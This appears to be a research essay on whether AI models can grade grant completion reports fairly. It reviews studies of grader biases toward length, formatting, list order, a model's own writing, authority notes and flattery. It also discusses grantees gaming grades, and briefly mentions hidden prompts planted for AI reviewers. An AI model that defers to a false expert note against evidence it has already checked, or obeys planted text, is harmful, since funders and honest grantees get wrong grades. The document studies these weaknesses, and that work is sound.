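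More runs don't remove any shared bias, and adding different models may not remove it either, as Gooen warned. In the Swedish study, the models' scores had an average correlation of 0.34 with each other but only 0.22 with the experts' scores. If the models agreed with each other only because they rewarded the same qualities as the experts, their correlation with each other would be about 0.05 (0.22 × 0.22) if the experts' scores were free of noise, or about 0.08 after allowing for how often the two panels disagreed.

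So the models were responding to something in the applications that the experts' scores didn't reflect. It could be real merit that the panels missed, or a shared bias toward a certain kind of writing. Either way, a funder shouldn't treat agreement among five models as five independent assessments. Sandström and Thelwall got slightly higher correlations by averaging across models, but the improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

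### A test on finished programs

The World Bank is well placed to run the test that was impossible for the REF because its scores were destroyed. The Bank's Independent Evaluation Group rates every completed project individually, so a researcher could compare AI and expert grades project by project. If the two sets of grades had a correlation of 0.5 across one year's 307 reviews, the true correlation would probably be between about 0.4 and 0.6. That range is narrow enough to distinguish a useful grader from a useless one, but too wide to choose between two good ones.

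The researcher would first have to remove the project team's own rating from each completion report. Otherwise the model could agree with the evaluators by repeating that rating or lowering it slightly. For the same reason, the model should have to predict the final rating better than the team's rating does. The projects should also be recent enough that the published reviews weren't in the model's training data.

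Other funders would need to run their own tests, because a good result at the World Bank might not carry over to a foundation that gets ten-page reports from small charities. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) found that agreement on student coursework was specific to the model, the instructions and the institution. A good result at the Bank would also show only that AI grades match the Bank's ratings, which, according to *Minding the Gap* (2023), reveal little about how much a project contributed to development.

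## Can a grader that reads reports tell whether the goals were met?

An AI grader that matched the World Bank's evaluators perfectly would also copy their mistakes, including any that come from a misleading completion report. To find out whether grades track real results, someone has to compare them with evidence that didn't come from the project.

### Project ratings and later results

*Minding the Gap*, by Diana Goldemberg, Luke Jordan and Thomas Kenyon, makes this comparison for projects that eight donors, including the World Bank, financed in 183 countries. The authors chose five sectors with regular national statistics. They measured education by primary school enrolment, health by the death rate of children under five, energy by access to electricity, water and sanitation by access to each, and fiscal management (how a government raises and spends money) by tax revenue as a share of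 the economy.

They first predicted each country's figure from conditions such as income per person and the age of the population, and from how much aid the sector had received. They allowed for lasting differences between countries and for changes that affected every country at once. Then they added the average rating of the sector's projects over the previous five years, giving larger projects more weight. If ratings track real results, countries whose education projects got good ratings should have had higher enrolment than predicted without the ratings.

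The ratings did not predict results in education, health or energy. In water and sanitation, better ratings went with very slightly worse results. Fiscal management was the only sector where better ratings went with better results. The amount of aid did have a small association with results. For example, doubling energy aid per person went with a rise of about 2 percentage points in access to electricity. Jordan told MIT GOV/LAB, a research group that studies governance, that the team had tried hard to find a significant effect of the ratings and failed.

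It isn't clear why fiscal management is different. It may be because a finance ministry can change the national tax share directly, while a school project may reach only a few districts.

An obvious objection is that many projects never aimed at these national figures. A project that trains university lecturers can deserve a good rating without affecting primary enrolment. The authors reply that unrelated projects could hide a real signal only if their ratings happened to cancel it out. That is too strong, because unrelated ratings can also drown out a signal. Suppose only a fifth of the rated money was for raising enrolment, and the other projects' ratings varied just as much but had nothing to do with it. The correlation between the average rating and enrolment would shrink to about a quarter of its true size:

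$$\frac{0.2}{\sqrt{0.2^2 + 0.8^2}} \approx 0.24$$

If half the money was for raising enrolment, the correlation would be about 70% as large. The authors report that most projects in this period pursued the goals they measured, so the milder case is probably closer to the truth.

A project can also deserve a good rating but have little impact, since a team can choose objectives that the country would have met without the project. The study therefore supports the claim that ratings are a poor guide to impact more strongly than the claim that evaluators misjudge whether projects met their goals.

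### What the text predicted

The authors then tried to predict results from the project documents. For 1,457 World Bank projects, they worked out whether the country's figure for the project's sector was above or below its predicted level five years after the project closed. They converted the projects' stated objectives, indicators and completion reports into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that can be compared to measure how similar texts are. They trained several models on 1,311 of the projects and tested them on the other 146. Given one project followed by better results than predicted and one followed by worse, the best models correctly identified the one with better results about 70% of the time.

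The project's rating contributed little to these predictions. The most useful predictor was how far a project's stated objectives differed from the norm for its sector and country, which the authors interpret as a sign that the team had adapted the project to local conditions. The text of the completion report also helped. In a later version of the study in *The World Bank Economic Review*, Goldemberg, Jordan and Kenyon call this "suggestive evidence" that the content of reviews may predict results even if the ratings don't.

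This seems encouraging for AI graders, because it implies that the reports contain information missing from the ratings. But adding information from the end of a project improved the predictions only slightly, so the models were mostly forecasting from the project's design rather than from how it had gone. They may also have been recognising countries, since two health projects that closed in the same country in the same year share the same national result. With only 146 test projects, the true success rate could be from about 60% to 80%.

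There is better evidence that an independent reader can correct a project team's generous ratings of its own work. Until 2019, staff in Australia's aid program assessed their own projects, and colleagues reviewed the assessments. Wood and Howes (2024) found that the share of projects judged successful fell sharply after the program brought in independent reviewers. They think the new assessments probably captured the damage from COVID-19 more accurately, so the reviewers weren't just harsher. An AI grader might produce some of the same improvement.

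### The Troubled Families programme

After riots in parts of England in 2011, the prime minister promised to "turn around" the country's 120,000 most troubled families by 2015. *The Troubled Families programme* (2016), a briefing for Parliament from the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending auditor, reports that local councils could claim up to £4,000 from the government for each family. They could claim part of it when they started working with a family and the rest when the family met certain criteria.

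A family counted as turned around if an adult moved off benefits into continuous work, or if its children were attending school and its crime and antisocial behaviour had fallen by set amounts. Youth offending, for instance, had to fall by a third in six months, so a teenager who went from three offences to two would have met that requirement. Councils didn't have to show that an improvement lasted.

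By May 2015, councils had reported success for 116,654 of 117,910 families, or 98.9%. The government checked 2,367 claims and found 115 of them invalid, just under 5%. If the same share of all claims were invalid, the success rate would still have been about 94%, so invalid claims can't explain much of the reported success.

A bigger problem was that the government divided by 117,910, the number of families it had asked councils to work with. It had also encouraged councils to take on more families in case some didn't improve, but it never collected the number of extra families or failures. According to Day, Bryson and colleagues (2016), in *National Evaluation of the Troubled Families Programme*, councils had worked with 129,124 families by December 2014. Dividing by that figure gives a success rate of about 90%.

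Even 90% doesn't show what would have happened without the program. For their official evaluation, Day and colleagues followed people from participating families in national records on benefits, work, school and crime. They compared them with people from families that met at least two of the program's criteria but hadn't started it. At first the two groups were very different: 57% of the participating group had an adult on out-of-work benefits a year before the program, compared with 28% of the other group. The researchers used statistical matching to make the groups similar in their recorded history and characteristics. These were the results 18 months after families joined:

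| Adults | In the program | Matched comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming out-of-work benefits | 45.3% | 45.3% |
| In work | 40.7% | 43.6% |

The difference in employment was small enough to be due to chance. The evaluators also found no consistent effect on school attendance or crime. But a separate survey found that participating families felt more confident about the future and more often believed they were managing well financially.

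The councils' claims and the evaluation can both be right. Councils looked for families in trouble, and some families' troubles ease without help. Many families may therefore have met the criteria for success while similar families outside the program improved just as much. HuffPost UK's *Claims Government 'Turned Around' Lives Of Troubled Families Misleading, MPs Say* reported that a parliamentary committee objected to "turned around" because it implied lasting change when the results were only short-term.

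The evaluation doesn't prove that the program achieved nothing. Some councils supplied poor data, and the researchers had to assume that people missing from the employment records weren't working. Day and colleagues caution that the results from these records aren't conclusive by themselves, though the survey also found no effect on work, school attendance or antisocial behaviour. *National evaluation of the Troubled Families Programme 2015 to 2020*, the official evaluation of the next phase, found benefits for some outcomes compared with a matched group.

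An AI grader that compared the councils' claims with the payment criteria would probably have confirmed a success rate above 90%, and under those criteria it would have been correct. But a good grader could have found faults in another claim, that the program had already saved taxpayers £1.2 billion, just by reading the government's own account of its method. The government took the average saving per family across seven councils, £11,200, and multiplied it by 105,671 families. Those councils' individual averages ranged from £4,740 to £48,724, and the government hadn't subtracted the cost of the program or the savings that would have happened anyway.

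### Three answers for the job-training grant

Suppose the 66% in the job-training grantee's completion report covers only the 300 people who finished the course, 198 of whom had jobs after six months. The other 200 dropped out, and payroll records show that 32 of them also found work. That makes 230 of the 500 people who enrolled, or 46%. The goal was 60% of everyone enrolled, so the grant missed it by 70 people.

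Now suppose 41% of a comparison group of similar people who didn't enrol were in work at the same point. The estimated impact is then 46% − 41%, or 5 percentage points. The course got about 25 more people into work than would have found it anyway.

| Figure | What a grader needs |
|---|---|
| Goal of 60% of those enrolled | The grant agreement |
| 66% of finishers in work | The completion report, if the grader trusts it |
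| 46% of everyone enrolled in work | Records that include the people who dropped out |
| 41% in work without the program | A comparison group |
| Impact of 5 points | The outside records and the comparison group |

If the report mentions both the 500 enrolments and the 300 finishers, a careful grader can work out that the share of all 500 in work is between 39.6% (198 people), if no dropouts found jobs, and 79.6% (398 people), if they all did. To meet the goal, at least 102 of the 200 dropouts would have to be working, which seems unlikely for people who left a job-training course early. The grader can't calculate the 46%, but it can conclude that the report hasn't shown that the grant met its goal, and ask about the missing 200. A grader that accepts the 66% because it is higher than 60% has misread the report, and a better model could avoid that mistake.

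A grader can't work out the 41% by reading the report more carefully. Comparing the finishers with the comparison group overstates the effect, because people who finish a course are often the ones who would have found work anyway. That comparison gives a difference of 25 points, five times the real estimate. If the course did nothing for the dropouts, all 25 extra jobs went to the 300 finishers, so the course raised their chance of working by about 8 points.

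The cost per job changes just as much. A $1 million grant comes to about $5,000 per job if we count all 198 jobs in the report, but $40,000 per job if we count only the 25 extra jobs.

With 500 people in each group, the estimated impact of 5 points has a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so the true impact could be anywhere from slightly negative to about 11 points. A funder can be confident that this grant missed its goal but can't be sure whether it helped anyone find work.

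### Agents that look things up

An AI agent can look for evidence that the grantee left out. Bosse and colleagues at FutureSearch built a system that settles questions about public events by sending three agents to research each question on the web. If they disagree, an agent running on another company's model breaks the tie. The system's estimated accuracy of about 95% comes from an expert who checked 100 answers and found four errors. With a sample that small, the true error rate could plausibly be from 1.6% to 9.8%. The expert needed an average of 13 minutes per question, even with help from AI.

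A grade often depends on several facts. If it depends on ten, and the agents have an independent 5% chance of getting each one wrong, the chance of at least one error is about 40%.

The questions were also unusually easy to check. The researchers kept 1,499 of the 14,073 they started with, using AI to filter out unsuitable ones, including any that an agent might not be able to answer. The question "Were at least 300 of these 500 trainees in work in March?" would have failed that test because the answer isn't on the public web.

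The agents were also bad at recognising when they couldn't know the answer. The expert decided that three of the 100 questions should be cancelled because the necessary data wasn't available, but the system cancelled only one of them. On their own, the three main agents, which ran on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, wouldn't have cancelled any of the 1,499 questions, and they tended to accept snippets from search results at face value. Newer models may do better, but a funder should still test for this before using such an agent, because for many programs the right answer is that nobody collected the data.

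If the funder has lawful access to payroll records, finding that 230 of the 500 people were in work is mostly a job for ordinary database software. An agent could help with messier tasks, such as matching misspelt names or noticing that the attendance sheets list 280 finishers, not the 300 given in the report.

Earnings records can also provide the comparison group. The Social Finance Institute's *Using Big Data to Understand What Works* (2026) invites training providers to join a project that the institute runs with Opportunity Insights, an economics research group. The project uses anonymised federal data on people's earnings and characteristics to estimate the impact of training courses by statistical matching. A funder that used this method wouldn't need the grantee's own account of who found work.

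Matching can only account for what the records contain. People who sign up for training may be keener to work than others with the same age and earnings history. If that keenness meant 44% of the trainees would have been in work without the course, rather than 41%, the true impact would be 2 points, not 5. More computing power doesn't solve this. Choosing trainees at random from the eligible applicants would solve it, but the funder has to arrange that before the course starts.

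### Why a forecast isn't a measurement

A model might be able to predict a program's impact without a comparison group. For *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (2026), Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. They had GPT-4, a model from 2023, simulate how people would respond to each version of a survey, then compared the simulated effects with the real ones. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), an earlier version of the study, gives a correlation of 0.85. The model did about as well as the combined forecasts of a group of people, but it systematically overestimated the effects. That would be a serious fault in a grader, since a funder needs to know how much a program helped as well as whether it did.

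Survey experiments are also very different from a six-month course. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) used a broader range of studies, nearly all randomised trials. Models without web access read researchers' plans and predicted results that came out after the models' training data ended. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made 862 forecasts for 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations and its average error was 0.098. Predicting the average effect from the other papers would have given a median error of 0.082 and an average of 0.122.

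For an outcome like having a job, one standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the share of people with jobs. That share was 41% in the comparison group, so one standard deviation is about 49 percentage points. If errors of the same size in standard deviations applied to the job-training grant, the median error would be 2.6 points and the average error 4.8. The median is surprisingly good, since a comparison between two groups of 500 people would have a median error of about 2 points from chance alone. But the average error is almost as large as the grant's estimated impact, because a few forecasts were badly wrong.

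A funder might reasonably ask why it should pay for a comparison group that is only a little more accurate than a cheap forecast. The answer is that they estimate different things. The impact of one program can be split into two parts:

$$\text{impact} = \text{typical impact of this plan} + \text{difference due to how this program went}$$

A forecast based on the plan estimates only the typical impact. Suppose ten organisations run the same course in similar towns, and their impacts range from −2 to 12 points with an average of 5. A model that predicts 5 points for all ten gets the average right, but the funder can't use its predictions to decide which courses to renew. If payment depended on the forecast, an organisation whose trainers never turned up would earn as much as the best one.

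Giving the model the completion reports would let it distinguish between the ten courses, but then its forecast would depend on what the grantees chose to write. Giving it reliable records of who found work would be much better. A model could then predict how many of the actual trainees would have been working without the course, and the funder could subtract that from the number who were working. Vivalt cites 2026 research in which Chetty and colleagues make this kind of prediction for people in workforce training, using what they call "digital twins". The prediction replaces the comparison group, but somebody still has to measure what happened to the trainees.

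Vivalt's forecasts may also be less accurate for ordinary grants. The studies being forecast had detailed public plans, and Vivalt acknowledges that well-documented studies may be the easiest to forecast. A small charity's grant agreement might describe its course in only two paragraphs.

Forecasts could still help a funder decide where to spend its evaluation budget. Vivalt also asked each model for a range that should contain the true result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the true result fell within the range between 75% and 83% of the time, and wider ranges were associated with larger errors. A funder could therefore pay for comparison groups where the range is widest and the decision matters most. It could also check claims that fall far outside the range. If the forecast range was 0 to 10 points and the job-training grantee claimed the full 25-point difference between its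 finishers and the comparison group, the funder would have good reason to ask what happened to the 200 people who dropped out.

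## How the writing of a report sways an AI grader

Suppose two organisations run the same job-training course in similar towns, and 58% of enrollees at each are in work six months later. One pays a professional writer for a 60-page completion report full of participants' stories, while the manager of the other writes 12 plain pages over a weekend. Both reports are honest and include the facts that matter, so a fair grader would give them the same grade.

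An AI grader might give different grades to two reports of the same results, because models respond to several features of writing that have nothing to do with those results. These biases can affect grades even when no one cheats, and averaging repeated runs doesn't remove them.

### Length and layout

Verbosity bias, the tendency to score longer text higher when its content is no better, probably comes from training. Developers tune chatbots with reward models, which learn from people's choices to recognise good answers. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) cites research in which reward models learned to give longer answers higher scores even when the extra text didn't help. It also says that GPT-4, a popular grader in 2023 and 2024, tended to favour the longer of two comparable answers.

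In one test, newer models seemed to have lost their length bias. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) had 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, choose between pairs of chatbot answers. For every model, the correlation between the answers' difference in length and the model's choice was below 0.011.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five of the same models on 50 pairs of answers in which one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but no better. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the model preferred the longer answer, minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one. A second test compared plain prose with the same content formatted with features such as headings and lists.

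| Model | Preference for longer answer (Soumik) | Correlation with length (Norman and colleagues) | Preference for formatted answer (Soumik) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.0011 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.0025 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.0009 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.0031 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.0035 | +0.68 |

If a model never called a tie, a score of +0.44 would mean that it chose the longer answer 72% of the time. The same models look very different on the two tests, probably because Norman and colleagues used answers that differed in quality as well as length. If a model has a good reason to choose the short answer in one pair, that choice can hide its preference for longer answers in another. Norman and colleagues warn against concluding from their result that verbosity bias is gone, and I think they are right. The bias seems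 to depend heavily on the model.

Models that tend to reject padded answers can still identify a more complete one. When Soumik cut some answers short, all five models chose the complete version over the shortened one at least 88% of the time.

This distinction matters for completion reports because they have to supply the proof that a program met its goals. An annex of payroll records should raise the grade, while forty pages of participants' stories mostly shouldn't. Formatting may be the bigger problem, since it had a stronger effect than length on four of the five models. A large grantee probably has a template with neat headings and summary boxes, while a small one may send a block of text.

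### The order of the cases

When a grader compares several cases at once, it may favour one because of its place in the list, probably because a model relies on position when it can't easily distinguish the better case. Norman and colleagues showed models each pair of answers in both orders, so an unbiased model would choose each position half the time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.2 percentage points, Claude Opus 4.6 by 0.4, GPT-5.4 by 8.3, and Alibaba's small Qwen 3 8B by 19.2.

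This bias has shrunk, at least in the better models. Earlier studies found that models changed their verdicts in 25% to 50% of pairs when researchers swapped the order. In the newer tests, the median model did so in 9% of ordinary pairs and 17% of harder ones. The higher rate on harder pairs fits the idea that position matters most in close calls, although Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on those pairs.

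Qwen 3 8B had the worst order bias, but it was the most consistent model when it graded the same pairs again, with a reliability of 0.992. A funder that checked only whether grades were repeatable would have ranked it first.

Order bias can't affect a grader that reads each report separately, as the World Bank's reviewers do. It could affect a foundation that gives a model thirty reports at once and asks for the best ten. If the foundation always listed them alphabetically, the same organisations would benefit every year. It's less clear whether position matters within one long report, for example if the damaging table is on page 55. These tests used short answers, and the researchers also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which a funder would probably leave on.

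### Text from the same or a similar model

Many grantees now draft reports with a chatbot, and the funder may grade them with the same chatbot. Self-preference is a model's tendency to favour its own writing. One possible cause is that the model recognises its own style and treats familiar text as good.

A model's bias towards its own writing is hard to measure, because the model may choose its own answer for being better. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, therefore used pairs of answers that two other models had scored as equally good. They also measured how often each of 20 models picked a given answer when it had written neither, and subtracted this baseline from how often it picked its own. Eight models favoured their own writing, nine were biased against it, and three showed no significant bias either way. LongCat-Flash-Chat,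 from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer 74% of the time against a baseline of 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19% of the time against a baseline of 42%.

Some of what looks like an AI grader favoring its own answers is uncertainty about which answer is right. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) took questions that a model had answered wrongly and replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer. When the first model acted as judge, it often chose the replacement too. On average, uncertainty about hard questions accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured.

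Labels can also create self-preference. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had models grade selections instead of prose, so that writing style couldn't reveal the author. Self-preference disappeared when the models didn't know who had made a selection. When a selection was labeled as the model's own, its score went up, no matter who had made it. A note in a completion report thanking a particular chatbot could conceivably raise the report's score if that chatbot is the grader.

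The most worrying evidence comes from job applications. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had models rewrite 2,245 résumés that people had written before AI writing tools were common. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, candidates whose résumés the grading model had rewritten were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified candidates with human-written résumés.

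Suppose a foundation renews 30 of 300 equally good grants, and half the grantees used the grading model to write their reports. An advantage of that size would give those grantees about 17 or 18 of the renewals instead of 15. The experiment used models from 2024, and current ones could behave differently.

Xu and colleagues also found that some models, including GPT-4o, did not consistently favour their own rewrites over another model's. These models may have favoured AI-polished writing in general. If so, AI writing tools could narrow the gap between rich and poor grantees, since a chatbot subscription costs far less than a professional writer. The disadvantage would then shift to organisations that don't use these tools or that work in a language the tools handle badly.

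A similar pattern in the review of scientific papers turned out to reflect the quality of the papers rather than a preference for AI-assisted writing. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) analysed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from machine-learning conferences. Reviewers who used AI scored human-written papers 0.25 points higher than other reviewers did, and AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. This difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for paper quality. Reviewers who used AI were more lenient towards weak papers in general, and more of the AI-assisted papers were weak.

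### Authority and a confident tone

A model learns from text in which experts are usually right, so it may defer to an expert even when the evidence it has contradicts the expert. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI agents, including Claude Opus 4.7, that judged whether other AI systems had completed tasks such as moving records between databases. The agents could check the facts by opening the database.

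The researchers then added one false note saying that an expert had already reached the opposite verdict. The note overturned up to 40% of previously correct verdicts, depending on the agent and the type of task. Even a casual remark from someone who had barely looked at the work overturned about 10%. Firmer wording and a more credible source made the effect stronger.

In 67% to 75% of the two Claude models' harmful reversals, the agent checked the evidence and reached the correct conclusion, then deferred to the note anyway. The Claude models also reversed themselves somewhat more often when they took more steps investigating a case, though those cases may have been harder.

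The note had roughly half the effect when the researchers placed it inside the material under review instead of in the agent's instructions. So a grantee that quotes a consultant's glowing verdict would probably have less influence than a funder's program officer who attaches a comment to the file. Notes claiming failure also did more damage than notes claiming success in four of the five sets of tasks.

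Suppose an AI grader would get 270 of 300 grades right by itself. Program officers attach a confident verdict to every report, and a fifth of those verdicts are wrong. At the worst rate Brown and colleagues found, 40%, the wrong verdicts would change about 22 correct grades to incorrect ones (270 × 0.2 × 0.4). The correct verdicts would also fix some of the 30 wrong grades, so without testing, the funder can't tell whether the verdicts help overall.

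The stated source of a text can also sway an AI grader. *The Silent Judge* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured answers labelled as human over answers labelled as AI, and favoured either kind over answers from an unknown source. GPT-4o most favoured answers labelled as an expert's. A large grantee can put a professor's name on its report, but a village association may have no expert to name.

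The evidence on citations is less consistent. *Time To Impeach LLM-as-a-Judge* (Huang, Vishwakarma and Sala, 2025) tested four small models and found that answers with unsupported references added won between 50% and 81% of the time. But in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, RN and Kumar, 2026), invented citations led three of seven models to make more mistakes about false claims and three to make fewer. All seven made more mistakes about true claims. The prestige of the cited journal made almost no difference. The models in that experiment were responding to claims, not grading reports, but the results suggest that adding citations won't reliably raise a grantee's score.

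### Persuasive language

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, tested whether persuasion works on 14 AI graders. To mathematical solutions containing deliberate errors, they added sentences that had no bearing on whether the solution was right. These sentences used one of seven techniques, including flattery, pity and appeals to the grader's earlier judgements. A likely explanation for how such persuasion works is that models trained on human conversation pick up its habits, such as returning a favour.

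The effects were small but common, and larger models weren't much less susceptible. The biggest average increase was 8%, when GPT-3.5 went from 3.88 to 4.19 out of 5 on one set of problems. GPT-4o, the most resistant model, gave scores up to 4.2% higher. In the detailed results for four models on six sets of problems, appealing to the effort behind the solution raised the average score in 23 of 24 cases, but appealing to pity raised it in only seven.

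A small shift can still change many grades. If a funder rounds scores to whole numbers, and the scores fall evenly between them, then

$$\text{share of reports that move up a grade} = \text{increase in score}$$

for any increase of less than one point. An increase of 0.31 would therefore move 31% of reports up a grade.

GPT-3.5's bigger problem was that it gave these faulty solutions averages of 3.9 to 4.4 out of 5 even without any persuasive sentences. A model that spots the error should be less likely to give a high score, whatever the tone. The newest model in the experiment was GPT-4.1 mini, from 2025, so these results may exaggerate the effect of persuasion on current graders. But the agents that deferred to a false expert were much newer.

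Completion reports also contain appeals to hardship that a grader shouldn't ignore. In a report on a job-training course, for example, the closure of the town's largest employer helps explain why only 58% of participants found work. The grader has to work out whether the hardship affected the result or merely makes the reader sympathetic. A test with maths problems can't measure how well it does that, because difficult circumstances are irrelevant to whether a maths solution is correct.

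### From short answers to long reports

Most of these experiments used short answers, and many asked the grader to pick the better of two. A completion report can be a hundred times as long, and the grader usually scores it against a rubric, not against another report. One flattering sentence may matter less in 60 pages. But the facts that should determine the grade are harder to find in a long report, so the general impression may affect the grade more.

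Scientific papers are a closer comparison. In *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026), a model from the Qwen family reviewed 984 papers. It then edited each paper over ten rounds in response to its own criticisms, with instructions to make only cosmetic changes. By the end, 36% of the papers scored higher and 22% scored lower. When the model reviewed the unedited papers again, 27% scored higher and 28% scored lower.

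Editing therefore helped a little, by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average. Papers that human reviewers had rejected gained more than accepted ones, which suggests that polish helps weak work most. Some edits reorganised the text and may have made the paper clearer. No human reviewers read the edited versions, so it isn't known how much of the gain was bias.

*LLM-REVal* (2025) reports that AI reviewers' average score for human-written papers rose from 5.69 to 5.94 after AI polished 40% of them. The reviewers also scored papers about the limitations of AI models lower than comparable papers on other subjects. They may mark down only that subject. But if they mark down bad news in general, a grantee that openly discusses its 200 dropouts could score lower than one that mentions them once in a table, which would penalise the candour that evaluators need.

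### Are people any better?

Polished writing sways human graders too. Xu and colleagues cite research by Wiles and colleagues in which software that improved the writing in résumés also increased hiring. AI graders' length bias may come partly from people, since reward models learn from human choices. At the conferences that Hatzel and colleagues studied, the papers people rejected were much shorter on average than those they accepted, but the longer papers may have contained more work.

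*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) describes an experiment at ICML, a machine-learning conference, that compared a permissive policy on reviewers' use of AI with a restrictive one. Reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5% to 7% longer, and their perceived quality was 0.08 points higher on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. Length explained part of the difference in perceived quality, which isn't necessarily a bias, because a longer review can be more useful.

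In the most direct comparison of AI graders with people, Soumik had two people judge 30 of the pairs that differed only in formatting. They chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average. Four of the five models chose it 73% to 97% of the time, and GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time. With so few pairs, the human figure could easily be off by 15 points, but that wouldn't close the gap with the most biased models. Most of these models were therefore probably swayed more by formatting than people are. The evidence isn't good enough to say whether the same is true of length, tone and authority.

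Human reviewers are less consistent than AI graders. In *Review Arcade*, the correlation between two human reviewers of the same paper was only 0.264, so a grantee's result depends heavily on who reads its report. But Sharma and colleagues found that the scores in reviews written entirely by AI were so close together that they barely separated good papers from bad ones.

An AI grader's consistency also means that the same grantees lose every time. Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI grader takes 0.3 points off every plainly written report, while human graders take off 0.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4 between graders. On a single grant, a small charity that writes plainly might gain by drawing a person who prefers plain writing. Over five grants with different human graders, its average loss would be 0.2 points, give or take about 0.18 (0.4/√5). With the AI grader,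 it would lose 0.3 points on each of the five.

A funder could measure both losses on its own reports. It could pay a writer to polish 100 old completion reports without changing the facts, then have the AI grade both versions of each. If the gap between the two grades had a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the estimated average effect of polish would have a margin of error of about 0.16. Testing human graders with the same precision would take more reports, because someone who had read the plain version would recognise the polished one. Different people would have to grade the two versions, and their ordinary disagreements would add noise.

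## What grantees do when they know how they are graded

A grantee that learns what an AI grader favours can deliberately supply it. Gaming means raising the grade without improving the result it is meant to measure. It ranges from tidying up the prose to fraud, and most of these tactics are much older than AI.

### From polish to fraud

In one version of the job-training grant, 230 of the 500 people who enrolled, or 46%, were in work after six months, against a goal of 60%. A manager who wanted a pass anyway would have several options, from the mildest to the most serious:

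- Polish the report. A chatbot can add clear headings, a confident summary and smoother sentences without touching the facts.
- Echo the rubric. If the rubric asks for a plausible case that the program produced the outcomes, the report can have a section with that title, however thin the evidence in it.
- Report only the good indicators. The 66% of finishers in work goes in the summary, and the report leaves out the 200 people who dropped out.
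- Choose easier clients. Suppose 70% of applicants with recent work experience would find a job without help, but only 30% of the others would. A course that taught nobody anything would report 50% in work if it took 250 of each, and 62% if it took 400 experienced applicants and 100 others.
- Time the count. Another 75 people may have held a job at some point in the three months before the count. If the grantee counts each person on a day when they were working, it gets 305 people, or 61%.
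- Invent evidence, such as payslips for people who never had a job.

The most serious tactic is planting text meant for the machine instead of the reader. According to *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026), this has been the main concern in discussions of how authors could manipulate AI reviewers of research papers.

The milder options are sometimes legitimate. A report that follows the rubric's headings is easier to grade, and a grantee that writes badly may deserve help. These options are also easier to detect, since a careful reader can notice that a report never accounts for 200 people. But choosing easier clients or timing the count alters the figures before anyone starts writing. Every sentence of the completion report can then be accurate, so even an excellent grader won't catch the problem if it reads only reports.

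### Dividing effort between results and presentation

A small model shows how a grantee might split its effort. Let $q$ be real results and $s$ be presentation, and let the grade be

$$\text{grade} = a\,q + b\,s$$

where $a$ and $b$ are how much a unit of each adds. The effort costs $q^2/2 + k\,s^2/2$. The squares mean that each further improvement costs more than the one before, and $k$ is how expensive presentation is compared with results. If each grade point is worth $w$ to the grantee, it chooses $q$ and $s$ to maximise

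$$w(a\,q + b\,s) - \frac{q^2}{2} - \frac{k\,s^2}{2}$$

The next unit of results earns the grantee $wa$ and costs $q$, so the grantee stops at $q = wa$. The next unit of presentation earns $wb$ and costs $ks$, so the grantee stops at $s = wb/k$.

Suppose a unit of results adds a full point to the grade and a unit of presentation adds half a point ($a = 1$, $b = 0.5$), and presentation costs a quarter as much as results ($k = 0.25$). Results and presentation then each contribute $w$, or half of the grade. If AI writing tools cut $k$ to 0.1, presentation contributes $2.5w$, or 71% of the grade. The total rises 75%, from $2w$ to $3.5w$, while results stay the same. A funder that looked only at the grades would think its programs had improved by that much.

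If every grantee's grade rose by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same. It can change when only some grantees get the tools that lower $k$. A grantee with $k = 0.1$ scores $w$ for its real results plus another $2.5w$, or $3.5w$ in total. A grantee with $k = 0.25$ whose real results are twice as good scores $2w + w = 3w$ and ranks lower.

Raising the stakes does no harm in this version of the model. If the funder doubles $w$, the grantee doubles its presentation but also its real results.

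### When higher stakes reduce real work

That result holds only if presentation doesn't take staff time away from real work. In a small charity, the person who writes the completion report may also visit employers to find jobs for trainees.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out what happens when one person has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. Pay for a measured task then does two things: it makes people work harder, and it draws their attention away from everything else. Their main example is paying teachers by their students' test scores. Teaching basic skills raises the scores and encouraging curiosity mostly doesn't, so a bonus can move a teacher's time from one to the other. (They also mention a South Carolina teacher who, in 1989, passed students the answers to improve her own rating.)

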